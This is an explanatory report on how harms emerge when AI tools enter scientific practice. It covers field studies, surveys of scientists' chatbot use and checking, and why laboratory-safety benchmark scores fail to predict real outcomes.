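# Studying the harms that emerge when AI is used in scientific practice: what field studies would measure

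## What is meant by harm that emerges when AI enters scientific work?

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage of research, from searching the literature to running instruments overnight. Most evidence about the safety of these systems comes from tests of the software alone. But some harms arise only when people use the software in a working laboratory, where they have habits and deadlines, equipment has quirks, and colleagues don't always check each other's work. Researchers from several fields have asked for studies of scientists at work to find these harms.

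### The tools, and where they enter a project

The most familiar tool is the chat assistant, a program that runs on a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it). It answers questions, drafts prose and writes code, and a person decides what to do with the output. Specialised predictive models each do one narrow scientific job. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) mentions others that have identified new antibiotics and predicted the properties of materials. The essay calls such models instruments, meaning that they carry out well-defined tasks within boundaries that human researchers set.

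Agents are less constrained. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) describes an agent as a program that plans its own steps and uses other tools, such as databases, to finish a task. One of the paper's examples is otto-SR, which produces systematic reviews (structured surveys of all the evidence on a question). Its developers claim it did the equivalent of twelve work years of reviewing in two days. An AI scientist system covers several stages of research, from hypothesis to paper, with little human input. According to its developers, Sakana's AI Scientist, an early example, takes a project from research idea through code and experiments to a full manuscript.

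Automated laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, connect this kind of software to liquid handlers, robotic arms and analytical instruments. ORGANA, a chemistry system that Hosseini and colleagues describe, takes a spoken instruction, translates it into a standard language for chemical procedures, breaks it into steps and carries them out. It alerts a researcher if the instruction is ambiguous or the outcome is unexpected. Cleaning an electrode can take six hours, and ORGANA can do it overnight without the chemist present.

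A single project may use most of these tools. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes their use stage by stage. At the start, assistants and agents summarise earlier work and propose hypotheses, sometimes with invented citations. In the planning stage, they help design experiments and draft the paperwork. Participants at a 2025 workshop that informed the essay discussed AI-generated consent documents for clinical trials and worried about their accuracy and who would be responsible for them.

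During data collection, robots run chemical and biological experiments, and "AI interviewers" question human subjects through a chat window. Software may also take the place of the human subjects. Hosseini and colleagues report on a team that interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each one. The simulations matched the real people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent of the time.

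During analysis, AI assistants clean and label data, and predictive models supply values that researchers once measured. Aiken and colleagues note that structural biologists learn to assume that every solved protein structure is wrong somewhere. A user from another field may not have had that training. Assistants then help write the paper, and publishers have begun to pilot AI checks of its citations. By that point a project may have passed through five or six AI tools chosen by different people, and quite possibly nobody in the group knows about all of them.

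### What makes a harm emergent

An emergent harm arises from using an AI system within a setting and would not show up in a test of the system alone. For scientific practice, the relevant sense of "emergent" is closer to safety engineering than to machine learning, where the word refers to abilities that appear unplanned as models grow. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point to the long history of "system safety" in aircraft and nuclear reactor control, where engineers study how components, people and incentives interact. They want the same for AI because deployments can combine with existing social and economic structures to produce risks that evaluations of individual systems might miss.

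In an invented example, a materials laboratory dries solvent-wet powders in an oven, and a researcher asks a chat assistant how to shorten the drying. The assistant recommends a higher temperature and adds, correctly, that the oven's extraction fan must run throughout. The researcher pastes the procedure into software that converts it into machine instructions. The software converts every setting the oven accepts, but it produces no instruction for the fan, which has a manual switch on the wall. For years a technician had loaded the oven by hand and turned on the fan on the way in, but nobody had written this habit down. This time a robot loads the oven overnight. The oven holds the set temperature exactly, but with the fan off, solvent vapour builds up and catches fire.

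The assistant's answer was right and would have earned full marks in a test, and the converter, the robot and the oven all met their specifications. The process lacked the technician's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely put into instructions. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, starts from the same weakness in traditional laboratory safety, which assumes that a person is present to exercise judgement at critical moments.

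An emergent harm often involves a model's error, but the setting determines whether the error does damage. If a model states a wrong boiling point, a test with an answer key will show the error, but the damage may depend on whether the person who used to look up boiling points still does. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) suggests one way such a harm could arise: a model given a narrow task may leave out an unexpected hazard that it would otherwise have reported. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would then make the human unlikely to find the hazard independently. The paper's setting is clinical, and the claim about the human is a prediction from older research on automation, so this is a hypothesis for a laboratory study to test.

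Deliberate misuse is also distinct from emergent harm. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, divide risks by the user's intent. A malicious user aims at a dangerous product, perhaps by asking an agent for a series of innocuous components that together make one. Unintended consequences arise during a harmless task, and most emergent harm is of this kind. But a malicious user's ability to cause harm may also emerge from using AI in a particular setting. How much an AI system adds to what a novice can do at a bench depends on the novice and the equipment as well as the system. For this reason, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are essentially evaluations of a human–AI team, and that focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks.

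Finally, an ordinary laboratory accident is one that would have happened without AI, such as a student dropping a flask while a chatbot is open on the next desk. To call the oven fire emergent, an investigator has to argue that the same people with the same oven and no AI would probably have avoided it. That comparison needs evidence from laboratories without the tool, or from before the tool arrived.

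These boundaries can shift. Tang and colleagues describe how an AI scientist might follow every procedural step correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have anticipated. Once a test includes that reaction, the failure becomes a known weakness of the model. Emergent harms found in field studies may therefore be added to later tests, which is a reason to run both kinds of study.

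### Five places where harm appears

Where a harm appears largely determines who could notice it. Harm at the bench is physical, such as an injury, a ruined sample or wasted material. When laboratory and field scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described what keeps them from using AI in physical work, they most often mentioned the consequences of an AI error in a set-up that is hard to build and maintain. One participant spoke of a surgery in a labmate's project that took close to 16 hours. Such caution probably keeps bench harms rare for now, so a study that only waited for injuries could take a long time to observe one.

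An AI error harms a research result when it goes uncorrected into a dataset or a paper. Many research tasks have no answer key, as Aiken and colleagues point out, so a wrong output can look like any other finding. Hosseini and colleagues trace such errors into decisions about drug approvals, clinical practice and conservation.

Harm in a person is a loss of skill or understanding. Deskilling means that someone loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a tool does the work. Hosseini and colleagues point out that research guidelines increasingly call for scientists to verify whatever an AI tool produces, but verification requires the skills that heavy delegation may weaken. Today's senior researchers learned the foundations by doing the work themselves, but their students may not, and the long-term effect is unknown.

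Harm can build up across a field while every laboratory in it believes it is doing well. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) refers to research on two such effects, rising output and a narrowing range of topics. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes a third, overload, in which scientific institutions struggle with AI-generated manuscripts that arrive faster than people can review them. A group gains by writing its papers in half the time, but if every group does the same, reviewers have twice the work.

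Outside science, the main worry is that dangerous skills will spread to people who would otherwise lack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failure to rule out a harm is weak evidence that the harm is real and better evidence that the tests were inconclusive.

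### Benchmarks, trials and field studies

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, with no human user and no working laboratory. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory safety, tests whether a model recognises hazards, including hard-to-see ones such as transparent glassware, and plans safely around them. *SciHazard* (2026) covers the misuse of science across 12 disciplines and reports that harmfulness scores rose by more than 32 percent in agentic systems with deep research capabilities. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and anyone can use them to compare two models on equal terms.

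A randomised controlled trial assigns participants to conditions by chance, such as working with or without an AI system, and compares their outcomes. Chance assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ in skill, ambition or workload from those who do not. When the outcome is what people achieve, the difference between the groups is called the uplift. If 30 of 100 participants complete a procedure with the system and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

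A field study observes people doing their real work in its usual setting, with or without random assignment. Investigators give up much of their control over conditions, but they can see things that nobody would have thought to build into a trial. In the case of the oven fire, a benchmark would have assessed the assistant's answer. A trial might have compared chemists with and without the assistant on a set drying task, very likely with a supervisor in the room. Only a field study would have given investigators a chance to be there when the technician stopped loading the oven.

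### Who has asked for such studies

The call to study these harms comes from specialists in AI evaluation, biosecurity researchers and people who study science itself, and no single document launched it. These groups use similar words for rather different requests.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) give the most general version in *Reality Check*, which separates first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the technology. They argue that benchmarks measure only first-order effects, and they call for a new evaluation ecosystem with testing hubs that draw on academia, industry and civil society. In their proposed "field testing", hundreds or thousands of people would use AI systems over days or weeks in a simulated and protected environment, with randomisation, surveys and logs. By the definitions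 above, this is closer to a trial than to a field study. Their examples come from education, finance, healthcare and employment, so applying the argument to science extends it.

After a conference in Singapore that more than 100 people attended, Song and colleagues listed field tests among the priorities for AI safety research. They propose following the model of drug development, starting with limited, controlled tests and gradually expanding to real contexts to uncover new risks and side effects. Their list of topics for such tests does not include scientific work, although uplift studies on biological attacks come close.

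Tang and colleagues write about AI scientist systems. They mostly propose licences for users, audits of usage logs, adversarial testing and broader benchmarks, rather than observation of researchers at work. But they also point out that there is plenty of data on what researchers write and very little structured data on how they work, meaning the order of their actions, the tools they use and the decisions they make. Only observation can fill that gap. They want the data to train safer agents, but an investigator could also use it to see where human checks happen and where they stop.

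Hosseini and colleagues call empirical studies of delegating research tasks to machines "sorely needed" because laboratories, journals and societies have to decide which tasks to automate, and some entry-level work may be worth keeping for the training it gives. In biosecurity, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls empirical studies of the human–AI interface essential. It argues that investigators should combine numerical outcomes with qualitative observation, since such studies will usually be too small for conventional statistical tests.

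Aiken and colleagues first ask for standing forums where scientists, funders and publishers can deliberate on how AI should and should not enter research. They also want more metascience (the study of how science works) and more evaluation of AI on research tasks. They suggest that US federal funders sponsor projects on how researchers use AI, and that the National Academies and similar bodies convene the discussion.

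So far, official bodies have been more visible for issuing guidance. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* mentions funders' and publishers' rules on AI in applications and peer review, and impact assessments by learned societies. Under such rules, scientists are supposed to disclose their use of AI and verify its output, but the rules don't show whether scientists do so or whether it helps. Bengio and colleagues define field-testing and observe that some harms surface only in deployment, but their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't count as a call for field-testing.

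### The case for better benchmarks and ordinary peer review

A sceptic could reply that peer review and replication already exist to catch wrong results, whether a student or a language model produced them. The sceptic could add that benchmarks are an easier way to find faults in AI than studies with people, which need ethics approval, recruitment and months of work. *SciHazard*, a benchmark with an automated judge, is intended to help the community diagnose, understand and mitigate scientific safety risks. Benchmarks can also be extended to cover hazards that testers once overlooked. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the demands of studies with people.

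The sceptic is largely right about hazards that testers can describe in advance. If a benchmark can show that a model overlooks glassware, a laboratory should not wait for an accident to find out. The argument is weaker for harms further removed from the model's output. Peer reviewers read manuscripts, so they do not see the oven or the student who never learned the technique, and the growing number of submissions is itself one of the harms in question. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives a precedent for failing to study the people who use a model. The field of explainable AI built methods on the assumption that a more transparent model would help people work with it, but later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

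Kulveit and colleagues propose using benchmarks to screen every model, simulated users for intermediate checks, and real participants for systems that are close to deployment. This answers the objection about cost reasonably well, but the objection about speed is harder to answer. By the time a year-long study of laboratories reports its results, the developer may have replaced the model, so findings about the model will date quickly. Findings about who checked the output, and which habits lapsed once a robot took over, should last longer, but confirming this would require repeating such a study across several generations of model.

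## How do scientists use AI now, and how much do they check?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google each published a large study of how scientists use AI, based on records of conversations with their own chat assistants. Earlier research relied mostly on publications, citations and patents, which appear long after the work and give only a rough idea of who used AI and for what. The new studies show much more clearly what scientists ask for, but it is harder to tell from them whether anyone checks the answers.

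### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employs or pays all three authors, had given these scientists free access to its latest models under a plan launched in July 2026. The scientists had applied for the plan, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, so they already wanted to use AI. Each sent about 320 messages on average. They are a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.3 million people a week who use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, as estimated by OpenAI in *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026).

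*科学家拿AI干什么* (智东西, 2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, reports that a program sorted the scientists' ChatGPT messages by research activity and that the researchers saw only the resulting labels. This protected the scientists' privacy, but *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays an objection from *Nature*'s coverage of the study that no human could verify the labels without access to the text.

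Reading and learning made up 28 percent of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication made up 27 percent. Coding, data analysis and other research activities made up the remaining 45 percent. These figures are averaged across scientists rather than across all messages, so a few very heavy users should not dominate them.

These shares don't show how risky each use is. A scientist may send forty messages to polish an abstract and one to ask how long a reagent stays stable at room temperature, and the single message could matter far more. Reading is the dominant use, which suggests that investigators should look there for errors that are hard to trace. If an assistant misstates a finding in a summary, the scientist may carry the mistake into the design of an experiment without copying a word of the summary.

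Sixty-eight percent of the scientists also used ChatGPT to develop ideas, counting only those who sent at least three such messages during the study. According to 智东西's breakdown of the idea-related messages, the scientist asked for improvements to an existing idea in about 36 percent, asked for help with a specific problem in about 35 percent, and asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in about 23 percent. The conversations usually end long before anyone could know whether an idea reached a paper, and Liao told *Nature* that how many of them do, and what effect they have there, remains an important open question.

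### What a follow-up message can reveal

The follow-up rate is the closest thing to a measure of checking in the ChatGPT data. Liao and colleagues counted how often a scientist responded to an output by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Scientists did this after about one-third of requests on average. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often on requests that required greater expertise.

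The share of answers that scientists check could be much lower or much higher than the third they follow up on. Suppose a chemist makes 300 requests and follows up on 100 of them. If the chemist uses 60 of those follow-ups to request a shorter paragraph or a friendlier tone, only 40 are checks. But the chemist may also have verified some of the other 200 answers outside the conversation, by running the code or opening the paper that the assistant mentioned, and the log would not show this. If the chemist verified 120 answers that way, the total checked is 160, or 53 percent. If the chemist verified none, it is 40, or 13 percent.

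The link with expertise also has two possible explanations. Scientists may be focusing on the answers where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, which would be reassuring. Or the model may do worse on difficult requests, so they notice more faults and ask for more fixes. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which answers were wrong, including those that nobody followed up on.

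Easy requests deserve at least as much attention. In the oven fire example, a classifier would record a routine request with no follow-up, and even a careful follow-up question would have produced another correct answer. The useful check would have been to go and look at the oven, which a chat log does not record.

OpenAI's team also surveyed 251 of the participants. Respondents estimated that AI let them work about 1.9 times as fast at the same quality, and that research coding would take nearly three times as long without it. But about 45 percent said the model was less useful because they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted by 许, doubts the reported gains, arguing that people judge their own productivity poorly and AI enthusiasts judge it even worse. The same doubt applies to what people say about their checking, since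 a scientist who skims an answer and finds it plausible may sincerely remember having checked it.

### How much of the saved time goes on checking

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The team came from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT's FutureTech research group and several universities.

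The 15 million interactions come from users of every kind, so the team had to isolate the scientific ones. A classifier first removed conversations that were educational or unrelated to work. A filter then kept only conversations tied to occupations in which research is common. Many people in those occupations are not scientists, so another classifier, built on the OECD's standard definition of research, picked out the scientific work. Each step can make mistakes, and those in the first may matter for the study of harm. A doctoral student who asks Gemini to explain a statistical method is both doing research and learning. If the classifier labels the conversation educational, the data will exclude it, and investigators will lose a case in which they might see whether a student acquires a skill.

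The survey respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in the *Scientific American* article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of the scientists who save time reported spending more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46 percent reported spending more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a tenth is about 40 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

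This is better evidence about checking than the follow-up rate, because it includes work outside the chat window. It suggests that most scientists who benefit from AI don't simply accept its output. But the figures measure effort, and investigators studying harm need the catch rate, which is the share of AI errors that someone notices before anyone acts on them. Two researchers who each spend an hour a week on verification would give the same survey answer, even if one reads the outputs for plausibility and catches one error in ten while the other recalculates the important values and catches eight in ten.

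Other things being equal, the scientists who save the most time with AI are those who check its work the least. A laboratory that reports large time savings may have found a reliable use for AI, or it may have stopped looking for mistakes. The 11 percent who spend a tenth or less of the time they save on checking would therefore be a good group to observe. Some of them probably work on problems where checking is quick. As Hall notes, a mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to build a predicted protein and try it in a living system. Five minutes of checking may be enough in mathematics but far too little in biology, so a field study would have to record what the check consisted of as well as how long it took.

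Both surveys probably reach more AI enthusiasts than a random sample of scientists would. Google's team recruited through online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires. Hall warns that frequent AI users may have been overrepresented. Of the respondents, 46.6 percent said they used AI intensively and only 7.2 percent rarely or never. The effect on an estimate of harm is unclear, because heavy users have more opportunities to be misled but may also know the tool's weaknesses better than people who rarely use it.

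### Hypotheses waiting for the bench

Speeding up desk work does not speed up physical steps such as growing cells. About 44 percent of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, rounds the 44 percent up to "nearly half".

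Suppose a laboratory thinks of four testable hypotheses a month and tests four, so its queue stays the same length. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses to six but the laboratory can still test only four, the queue grows by 24 in a year. The laboratory can let it grow, drop a third of its new hypotheses, or test each one in two-thirds of the time.

Most good laboratories had a long list of ideas before chat assistants existed, and whether such a list does harm depends on how people respond to it. If they discard the weaker ideas after a proper discussion, the list may even improve their choices. But they may let the model rank the ideas and stop asking why a hypothesis came out on top. They may also cut repeat measurements or controls (comparison runs that rule out other explanations) to get through the list faster, or publish a prediction without doing the experiment. Codreanu and colleagues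 report that their data already show one response, a shift towards safer questions, which matters more for a field as a whole than for any single group.

None of this shows that AI caused the backlog, because a laboratory that had lost its technician would give the same answers about bottlenecks and untested ideas. An investigator could get better evidence from dated notebooks by comparing the number of hypotheses entering the queue, the number tested and the controls per test before and after a group adopted the tool. If the controls per test fell as the queue grew, and similar groups without the tool did not see the same fall, the case for a harm would be fairly strong.

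Google's developers see their own products adding to the same pressure. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions for science funders and policymakers. Automated laboratories could relieve some of the pressure, but probably not soon. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that the experiments that can be automated are still limited, mostly to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

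### Work that leaves no log

A provider sees only the use of its own tool. Codreanu and colleagues acknowledge that a study of chat assistants alone would miss much of scientists' AI use, since the scientists they surveyed use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. A structural biologist might get a predicted protein shape from a specialised model, ask Gemini to write code that analyses it and use ChatGPT to describe the result. Google's log would contain the code request, and OpenAI's would contain the description. If the prediction was poor and the biologist didn't ask either assistant about it, both logs would look normal.

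Interviews can cover a scientist's use of several tools, but few have been done. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) identifies only three earlier studies of how scientists use AI in their workflows, all of them about work at a computer. It describes one of these, by Wagman and colleagues (2025), as an examination of how scientists and operations staff at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States used the laboratory's internal chatbot, for example to write emails, reports and manuscripts. An employer's own chatbot is a promising place to study harm, because the employer could in principle link its use to particular projects and then ask the people involved what happened next. Such a study would still miss anything that staff typed into another company's tool.

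*Beyond the Desk* reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on research in fields such as nuclear fusion, primate behaviour and biochemistry. Most interviews took place where the participants worked, often at the bench, so that they could point to equipment as they explained their work and where they used AI. The interviewers deliberately left "AI" undefined. Most participants talked about ChatGPT and similar assistants, but some nuclear scientists meant data classifiers that their organisation had built in the 2010s. Respondents to surveys about how often scientists use AI may also differ in what they take the term to mean.

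Besides the fear of errors in high-stakes set-ups, the participants described two barriers to using AI in physical tasks. The first was access, since it is hard to consult a chat assistant in a clean room or at a remote field site. The second was tacit knowledge. A fusion scientist may judge by feel whether a tiny fuel capsule is sound, and a text-based model has no record of that sensation to learn from. One of the field roboticists uses AI every day but doubted that it could match how an expert improvises with the materials available to get a rig working on a volcano. A usage survey would count him as a daily user but would not show that he doesn't use AI for the physical work.

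The access barrier could create a harm. Scientists who can't reach the assistant at the bench may ask their question at a desk beforehand, then work from notes or memory. They can't easily ask about an unexpected colour or a missing part during the procedure, and no log connects the assistant's answer to what they did. *Beyond the Desk* does not report such a case, but an observer could look for one by asking, at each step of a procedure, where the instruction came from.

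The study had 12 participants, recruited partly through the interviewers' personal contacts, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It also records what people say about their work, and an interviewer who visits for an hour will rarely be present when something goes wrong. Unlike the logs, though, interviews let participants raise things that nobody had thought to classify. In the oven case, an interviewer who asked the technician to demonstrate the loading might have seen the technician reach for the fan switch.

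### Use that employers and journals do not know about

Some AI use is missing from official records because the people involved have reason not to disclose it. Unsanctioned use means using AI tools that an employer has not approved or does not know about, such as a personal chatbot account for working with unpublished data. An AI provider's logs may include such use, but the provider usually cannot identify it because it does not know what each university or company permits. Employers know their own rules but can see only the use of tools they supply.

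Scientists may behave similarly in peer review, where journals set the rules. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, called this somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or prohibit it. The figure doesn't show how many scientists broke a rule, because some journals may have allowed the use and automatic labels may not reliably distinguish a confidential manuscript under review from a colleague's draft. The rules for authors are looser, but compliance seems to be poor. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but that very few declare it.

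Undeclared AI use makes other errors harder to catch. A reviewer who knows that a model extracted the data for a table can ask how the authors verified the extraction. Otherwise, the reviewer will probably assume that a person read each paper. Similarly, a supervisor may check a new student's calculations closely but trust an experienced postdoc's, without knowing that a chatbot now does the postdoc's calculations. If something later goes wrong, the log trace (the recorded sequence of prompts, outputs and decisions behind a result) may be in a private account or may no longer exist.

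Direct questions are likely to undercount this behaviour, particularly if the employer sends out the questionnaire. Survey researchers can use a list experiment instead. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless workplace habits and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as pasting unpublished data into an AI tool that the employer has not approved. If the first group averages 1.8 habits and the second 2.1, the difference suggests that about 30 percent of respondents have the fifth habit, and most individual answers don't reveal whether the respondent is one of them.

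This method makes the estimate less precise. If a survey had 637 respondents, as Google's did, and their answers typically varied by about one habit from person to person, the 95 percent confidence interval around that estimate would run from roughly 15 to 45 percent. A laboratory director could conclude that the practice is common, but could not detect a modest change after a new policy. The survey also would not show what people pasted or whether any damage followed. An investigator could learn that only from staff who trust that an honest answer will not reach their employer.

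## Why can a good benchmark score fail to predict what happens in a laboratory?

The amount of harm in a laboratory depends on more than how often a model is wrong. It also depends on how often people use the model, whether they notice its errors, and what happens when they don't. A simple formula separates these quantities:

Expected harms = uses × share of outputs with a material error × share of those errors that nobody catches × share of uncaught errors that cause harm

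A material error is one that would matter if someone acted on it, such as a wrong concentration in the recipe for a solution. A benchmark estimates only the share of outputs with an error, and the estimate holds only for work that resembles the test. It doesn't estimate the share of material errors that nobody catches, which is one minus the catch rate.

### How a better model can do more harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scientists at an institute consult an AI assistant 10,000 times a year and 5 percent of its outputs contain a material error. The scientists catch 90 percent of these 500 errors. If one in ten of the remaining 50 does damage, the institute can expect 5 harms a year. It then switches to a better model, with errors in only 2 percent of outputs, but the scientists catch only 60 percent of these 200 errors. That leaves 80 uncaught errors, and the expected number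 of harms rises to 8. A benchmark would correctly rank the second model as more accurate, even though the expected harm is greater with it.

The catch rate can fall even if scientists check as carefully as before. Perhaps 450 of the first model's errors were obvious and 50 were subtle, and the scientists caught all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If the developer fixes 300 of the obvious errors, 150 obvious and 50 subtle ones remain. With the same checking, scientists will now catch 150 out of 200, or 75 percent, and the institute will still have 5 harms even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. Less careful checking would explain only the further drop from 75 to 60 percent, which causes the 3 extra harms.

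The scientists may also use the better model more often. If good results lead them to consult it 20,000 times a year, the number of harms rises from 8 to 16.

Scientists also make mistakes without AI, so an investigator has to compare these totals with the harm from the same work done without it. Suppose the scientists working alone would make a material error in 3 percent of the same 10,000 tasks, and they or their colleagues would catch 80 percent of those errors.

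| | First model | Better model | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Material errors | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Errors nobody catches | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Harms, at one in ten | 5 | 8 | 6 |

On these numbers, the first model prevents one harm a year and the better model adds two. But without AI, the scientists might have had time for only 5,000 tasks, in which they would have caused 3 harms. The first model would then lower the harm per task but raise the yearly total from 3 to 5. Whether the institute is better off depends on what the extra 5,000 tasks were worth.

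The formula counts a ruined sample and a burned hand as one harm each, so an investigator should keep separate totals for different kinds of damage. It also misses cases like the oven fire, where the assistant's answer was correct and the error term was zero. Investigators could define an error as any output that is unsafe where someone uses it. But then a benchmark could no longer measure the error rate, because the people who write test questions don't know about local conditions such as the fan switch on the wall.

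### How the form of a test changes the score

Even the error rate depends heavily on question format. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with open-ended tasks such as identifying the hazards. On multiple-choice questions without images, the best score was 86.55 percent, compared with 65.52 percent for people who had no reference materials. On hazard identification, the best score was 67.85 percent.

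A multiple-choice question shows the right answer next to the wrong ones and reveals that there is a safety issue to find. With four options, guessing alone earns about 25 percent. A scenario gives no such help, so nothing points out a hazard that the model leaves out. A chemist asking about a real procedure is closer to the scenario than to the multiple-choice question.

Open-ended answers, which Zhou and colleagues examined in a separate test, are harder to score, and their length can affect the result. Suppose experts list five hazards in a scenario. A model that names six hazards might include three of theirs, and a model that names 25 might include all five. If the score depends only on how many of the experts' hazards appear, the longer answer does better. But a researcher in a hurry may get more from the shorter one, because few people will read 25 warnings before starting a routine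 procedure. The error rate would then improve on the benchmark while the catch rate in the laboratory got worse.

Developers have since released much stronger models than those 19, but newer benchmarks still show lower scores on open-ended work than on questions with set answers. *LABSHIELD* used cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then named the hazards, explained the risk and wrote a plan. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 out of 100 on the multiple-choice questions and 53.7 on the combined safety score for the open-ended part. Human annotators with training in the field scored 92.0 and 87.3.

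Some of GPT-5.2's drop must come from the scoring, because the safety score averages ten measures and some are strict. But the human scores fell by only about five points under the same rules, so strict scoring is probably not the whole explanation. The human scores may be somewhat inflated, because people tend to agree with reference answers written by others with similar training.

On average, GPT-5.2 named 70.4 percent of the unsafe factors that the annotators had marked, but only 41.8 percent of the factors it named were on their list. For the human participants, the figures were 84.8 and 89.6 percent. Some of the model's extra warnings may have been reasonable, but a user who finds more than half the warnings irrelevant has good reason to start skipping them.

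A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice score could choose badly. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2 percent, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2. OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score in the main comparison, 78.5 percent. But in the high-risk tasks, where a model should stop and alert someone or refuse outright, o3 rated the danger too low 45.7 percent of the time, compared with 32.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 5.5 percent for the humans.

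The automated judge that scored the plans ran on GPT-4o and was unreliable. It gave GPT-4o's plans 78.4 out of 100 for being workable and safe, although only 32.9 percent of them matched what the experts would have done. For human plans the two figures were close, at 88.4 out of 100 and 85.4 percent. The benchmark reports both measures for this reason, but the judge's score alone would have made the model look far safer than it was.

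More recent models have not obviously closed the gap. *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests decisions about laboratory work, includes 21 items on experiment safety. GPT-5.5 scored highest of eight models on these items, at 50.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 85 percent on items about experiment notes and no more than 40.5 percent on safety. Each safety item is worth nearly five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between the notes and safety scores, which an average over both would hide, is too large to dismiss for that reason, although the safety items may simply be harder.

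### What the question leaves out

Whoever writes a test question includes the facts needed to answer it, but someone asking for help in a laboratory has to know which facts matter. Suppose a student asks an assistant how fast to spin a tube of delicate cells in a centrifuge, without mentioning the size of the rotor, and the assistant suggests 3,000 revolutions per minute. At that speed, the force on the cells is about 800 times gravity if they are 8 centimetres from the centre of the rotor and about 1,600 times gravity if they are 16 centimetres away, so a speed that suits one centrifuge may ruin the sample in another.

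The model might score full marks on a question that stated the rotor's radius and asked for the force, but the student never mentions the radius because they don't know it matters. An experienced colleague would probably look at the machine first or ask which rotor was in it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that good teamwork requires systems that ask clarifying questions and express uncertainty, while current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers. A model tuned to score well may therefore be less likely to ask about the rotor, which would have saved the cells.

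A skilled user can get much more out of the same model. A centrifuge specialist would ask for the force instead of the speed, and would notice if the number looked high. The error rate therefore depends partly on the user, and a score from questions written by experts will tend to reflect expert use. This matters most for novices, which is why biosecurity researchers have had novices do real laboratory work.

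A good benchmark score can also fail to predict laboratory results because lab work depends on tacit knowledge. A written protocol may call for gentle mixing, and a technician knows from practice how gentle that is and what the liquid looks like when it has been overmixed. BioLP-bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether models can find critical mistakes inserted into the text of laboratory protocols. But a protocol with no mistakes can still fail because the reader lacks the practice to carry it out, and a model that works from the text can't detect that.

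The software around a model also affects its performance. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard for LABBench2, a suite of biology tests, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.564 out of 1 with tools and a high reasoning setting, and about 0.40 in its basic form. A laboratory manager who reads the first figure and then buys the basic version gets a system that does considerably worse on the same tests.

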